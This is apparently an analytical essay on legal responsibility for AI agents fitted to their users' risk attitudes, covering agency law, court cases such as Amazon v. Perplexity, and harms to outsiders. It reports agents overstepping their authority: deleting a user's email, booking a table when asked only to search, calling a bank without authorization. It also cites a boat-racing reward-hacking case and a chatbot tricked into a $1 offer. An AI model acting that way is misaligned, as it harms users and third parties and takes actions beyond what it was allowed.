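It seems fair to shift some responsibility from the developer to the user when an agent takes a risk the user would have taken herself. A traveller who authorized her agent to decide for her has little to complain about if it takes exactly the gamble she would have taken. But a developer would find it hard to prove that she would have taken it. Current models are poor at predicting individuals, so this claim is often a guess by the company that benefits from it.

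The injured cyclist has a different complaint, which may be stronger if the agent closely matches its user's attitudes to risk. Clatterbuck and colleagues distinguish negligence, where someone is unaware of a risk they may have had a duty to discover, from recklessness, where they know about the risk and don't take adequate precautions. A driver who never has her brakes checked is negligent, and one who knows they are bad and drives anyway is reckless. A developer that hasn't measured its users' attitudes might only be negligent. If it has measured them, found that a user is reckless and built an agent that accurately copies that user, it knows about the risk, and releasing the agent without adequate precautions could be reckless.

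The developer also knows about all the other copies. Suppose 50,000 of its users drive recklessly, and each user's faithful copy has a 1 in 10,000 chance of seriously injuring somebody in a year. The developer should expect five such injuries a year, and can be more than 99% sure of at least one.

Even if these people would have driven recklessly anyway, as the developer could reply, the copies add risk unless each agent replaces its user's own driving, trip for trip. An agent can act far more often than its user did, and the user may have held back for reasons the agent doesn't share, such as fear or tiredness.

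### Authority in agency law

Agency law has a test for when one person's act counts as another's. The Restatement (Third) of Agency is the usual summary of that law in the United States. As Open Casebook's *Actual Authority* (2024) explains, an agent has actual authority when they reasonably believe, at the time of acting, that the principal wants them to act that way. The belief must come from something the principal said or did.

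The legal test is close to the proposal, since both depend on what the agent thinks the principal wants. But a good prediction can fail the legal test. Suppose a human travel agent books a tight connection because 90% of travellers her client's age would accept it. Her guess may be sensible, but it is based on other people's behaviour. The client's own past bookings would be better grounds, at least once the client had asked for a ticket.

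Authority extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the task. In Open Casebook's example, someone told to fix a car's brakes can presumably order the parts but can't open a laboratory to develop new braking technology. A human assistant who forgot an instruction not to delete anything would also lack authority to delete, because the assistant could not reasonably believe that deletion was welcome. By that standard, Summer Yue's email agent had no authority to delete her messages, even if its program had lost her instruction.

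Software fits the rest of the doctrine badly. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006) defines agency as a relationship between two persons who both agree to it. Mik's *A Warning on Agentic AI* (2026) reviews an article by Deborah DeMott, the Restatement's sole reporter, or lead author. DeMott regards an AI agent as an instrument that a developer creates and a user deploys, not as the legal agent of either.

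A human agent who causes a loss may have to pay for it. An AI agent has no assets, so the loss must fall on the user, the developer or whoever suffered it.

Other legal rules would have odd results if applied to software. The law treats a principal as knowing the relevant facts that her agent knows, so the traveller could be treated as knowing every fare condition her software agent has processed. DeMott thinks such a rule could simplify lawsuits. Mik is wary, partly because it is hard to work out what information a model holds from its internal numbers.

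Agency law also protects outsiders. Under the rule in Open Casebook's *Apparent Authority* (2024), a principal is bound if her own words or conduct lead a third party to reasonably believe that the agent may act for her. If the traveller gives an assistant her hotel account and credit card, the hotel may be entitled to rely on a booking she had privately forbidden. DeMott thinks this idea could help establish liability for AI agents. Mik answers that people dealing with a company's website may not think of the software as a separate party, and that the user of a tool is responsible for it anyway.

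Riedl and Desai, in *AI Agents and the Law*, say that computer scientists have worked hard on getting an agent to do what its principal wants but have neglected loyalty and third parties, both central to agency law. The proposal to fit agents to their users has the same limitation, because even perfect predictions of a user's choices would not show what the agent owes the hotel or the cyclist.

### What courts and legislators have decided

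In *Moffatt v Air Canada* (2024), the airline's chatbot had promised a customer a bereavement refund that company policy didn't allow. Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its representatives, including a chatbot. A tribunal in British Columbia treated the chatbot as part of the airline's website and held the airline to the promise. Clatterbuck and colleagues contrast this with a Chevrolet dealership that didn't have to sell a car for $1 after a user tricked its chatbot into offering that price.

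Both cases are about a company's own chatbot, whereas the traveller's agent would deal with companies for her. Vogel (2026), in *EqualAI CEO*, reports a small dispute that is closer to her situation. An investor asked an assistant called Instinct to find available dinner reservations, but it booked a table, and he had to pay a $200 cancellation fee. If the Air Canada reasoning applies to users as well as companies, the restaurant could charge him because he had deployed the assistant. That reasoning would not settle whether he could recover the money from the assistant's developer.

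In August 2026, a US federal appeals court ruled in a case about an AI assistant that can browse and shop on Amazon for its users. The assistant is part of Perplexity's browser, Comet. It takes screenshots on the user's computer and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions. Amazon had told Perplexity to keep the assistant out of its store, and sued in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking. A district court ordered Perplexity to stop while the case continued.

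In *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, a three-judge panel of the Ninth Circuit lifted that order (Smith, 2026). The anti-hacking law applies to "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer without authorization. "Whoever" means a person, and the judges considered the assistant a tool. On the evidence so far, the user was the one accessing Amazon, with the tool's help. Smith added that Amazon's reading of the law could expose ordinary users to criminal charges for helping Perplexity.

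The decision was the first by a federal appeals court on AI agents and this law, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Amazon asked the full court to reconsider, but MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place in September.

The panel decided only who "accesses" a website, and only for the purpose of a temporary order. It expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as injury claims. Amazon can still restrict agents through its terms of service. The finding that the user is the one accessing the site could then work against her, because she may be the one breaking the terms.

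Vogel reports that California law now stops companies from avoiding civil liability by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. One step in Sparrow's argument is that developers are excused because their machines are autonomous, and the California law rules this out as a legal defence. It doesn't determine how a court should divide a loss between developer and user. Senators Hawley and Murphy have proposed extending the federal anti-hacking law to developers and operators whose agents recklessly cause damage.

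Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, suggests dividing responsibility according to whether the person and the agent's work was pure tool use, collaborative planning or "autonomous drift". Ordinary product law would still govern tool use, and for collaborative planning Yao draws on how the law treats people who act in concert. The traveller's agents could fall into any of these categories. Agreeing on an itinerary with her over ten messages looks like collaborative planning, while buying a ticket when she asked only for prices looks more like drift. A fitted agent blurs this distinction, because it may carry out a plan that she would have made but never did.

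It is sometimes hard to find anyone to sue over an AI agent's actions. In a paper quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026), Shruti Rajagopalan argues that making agents legal persons is neither necessary nor sufficient. Corporations and other nonhuman legal persons have always acted through people whom the law can find, question and replace, but an AI agent may have no such person behind it.

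### Harms to other people

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe several ways in which fitted agents could harm outsiders. The simplest is that a reckless user gets a reckless agent. Agents have already caused trouble for others. Vogel mentions one that called a bank, without authorization, to file a complaint, and a public record by the security firm Manifold that lists 59 incidents since July 2025. But neither example shows that an agent did harm because it had copied its user's taste for risk, so that link is still conjecture.

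A cautious user's agent can also be dangerous, if it takes reckless steps to give her the safety she wants. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine someone who hates being late and whose car therefore drives 30 mph over the speed limit. Suppose missing her flight would cost her $1,000, and speeding raises her chance of catching it from 80% to 95%. Leaving aside the danger to her, the speeding is worth:

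- 0.15 × $1,000 = $150, if she considers only the average
- (0.95² − 0.80²) × $1,000 ≈ $263, if she squares probabilities, like Kate

If speeding also adds a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $5 million injury to someone else, its average cost to other people is $500. An agent that counted this cost would slow down for both users, but one that considered only its user's preferences would speed for both. Kate's caution would give that agent a stronger reason to speed.

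This example is invented, but AI systems do sometimes pursue a goal by bad means. Clatterbuck and colleagues cite a program trained on a boat-racing game that circled through the same targets to collect points and never finished the race. This case doesn't show how often a real agent would endanger people to please a cautious user.

There is better evidence for the danger from many agents acting together, though most of it comes from older technology. Clatterbuck and colleagues point to flash crashes, sudden falls in markets dominated by high-speed automated trading. Suppose 10,000 investment agents each have a 1% chance of selling on a given day. If they decide independently, about 100 sell each day, and the number is rarely below 70 or above 130. If they all respond to the same signal, all 10,000 sell on one day in 100, and none sell on the other 99.

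One argument for fitting agents to individuals is that users with different attitudes won't all sell at once. A menu of five preset agents would produce more uniform behaviour. But the advantage shrinks if fitted agents drift towards the tendencies of their shared model, as digital twins did in tests by Peng and colleagues.

Bold agents could also put pressure on cautious people who don't use them. Clatterbuck and colleagues compare this to Chicago traffic, which sometimes moves 20 mph over the limit, so that careful drivers have to speed to keep up. Agents willing to gamble on rising prices could force cautious buyers to do the same or leave the market. They offer no measurements of this effect.

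Harm from unequal access to agents is also conjecture. If 1,000 people have an equal chance at 100 concert tickets, each has a 10% chance of getting one. If 200 of them have agents that always get in first, the other 800 have no chance. Nobody knows whether agents will give their users that large an advantage, or whether cheap agents will soon be available to everyone.

Clatterbuck and colleagues quote the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson's principle that exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only as part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. This helps explain what agents owe to outsiders. Ordinary driving arguably meets the standard, since most people benefit from roads and accept some danger from other drivers. A car that speeds to save its passenger $1,000 doesn't meet it, because a cyclist it endangers gets none of the benefit. The user's consent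 doesn't change this, since she can accept risks only for herself.

### Limits, track records and a division of responsibility

Clatterbuck and colleagues recommend that developers limit the risk attitudes an agent may adopt. Because these limits also protect other people, the charge of paternalism is much weaker than it is for limits that protect only the user. A better objection is that limits on attitudes would not stop the speeding car, whose user is cautious. Developers also need limits on actions, such as a maximum speed that no preference can override. Desai and Riedl (2026) argue that ordinary software design can control AI agents in ways that are arguably stronger than how the law disciplines human agents. But somebody still has to choose the limits, and Clatterbuck and colleagues note that driving 30 mph over the speed limit is clearly reckless, while 15 mph over is harder to judge.

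They also recommend publishing agents' track records, which would show users and regulators how each agent behaves. But the records they suggest for AI travel agents, such as missed flights and money spent, cover only what happens to users. Even a full record of harms to others would not lead every user to choose a safer agent, because some users benefit when other people bear the risk.

Serious harms are also rare, which makes them hard to measure. To be 95% confident that an agent injures someone on fewer than 1 in 10,000 trips, a developer needs about 30,000 trips without an injury. No agent fitted to one traveller will make that many, and the developer may have to start counting again after a major update. Records can also be late and incomplete. In Manifold's list, the median incident took 70 days to become known, and security controls detected only 11 of the 59 incidents.

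The remaining recommendation is to make clear who is responsible for what. Clatterbuck and colleagues praise Google for promising to take on the legal risk if a user's work with one of its AI tools leads to a copyright claim. Vogel wants companies to decide in advance who investigates an agent's unauthorized actions, who can halt the agent and how users get their money back. Vogel's organisation, EqualAI, ran a simulated crisis for executives in which the imaginary company's contracts didn't specify who was responsible for an agent's error, and its records weren't detailed enough to reconstruct what the agent had done.

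A clear division of responsibility can still be a bad one. A whistleblower accused Uber of being "very clever about liability as opposed to being smart about responsibility". Making Vasquez responsible did little good unless she also had the time and information to prevent a crash. A contract between a developer and a user can't take away the cyclist's right to sue either of them. And a user who accepts liability for her agent may not be able to pay him.

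*Delegation Rights* (Zhang and Xu, 2026) combines some of these remedies in an economic model of agents that use people's online accounts. If platforms such as Amazon can block any agent, users and developers have less reason to invest in useful ones. If users can send in any agent they like, developers have too little reason to prevent harm to the platform and other people. Zhang and Xu propose giving protected access to agents certified as meeting standards for security, permission and record-keeping, while letting platforms block the rest. Their simulations use assumed values, so they illustrate the idea but don't show how large the benefit would be.

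A handful of preset agents would be simpler to certify than a million fitted ones, since a certifier could test each preset agent thoroughly. For fitted agents, the certifier would probably have to test the limits they all share and check that no user's preferences could override those limits.
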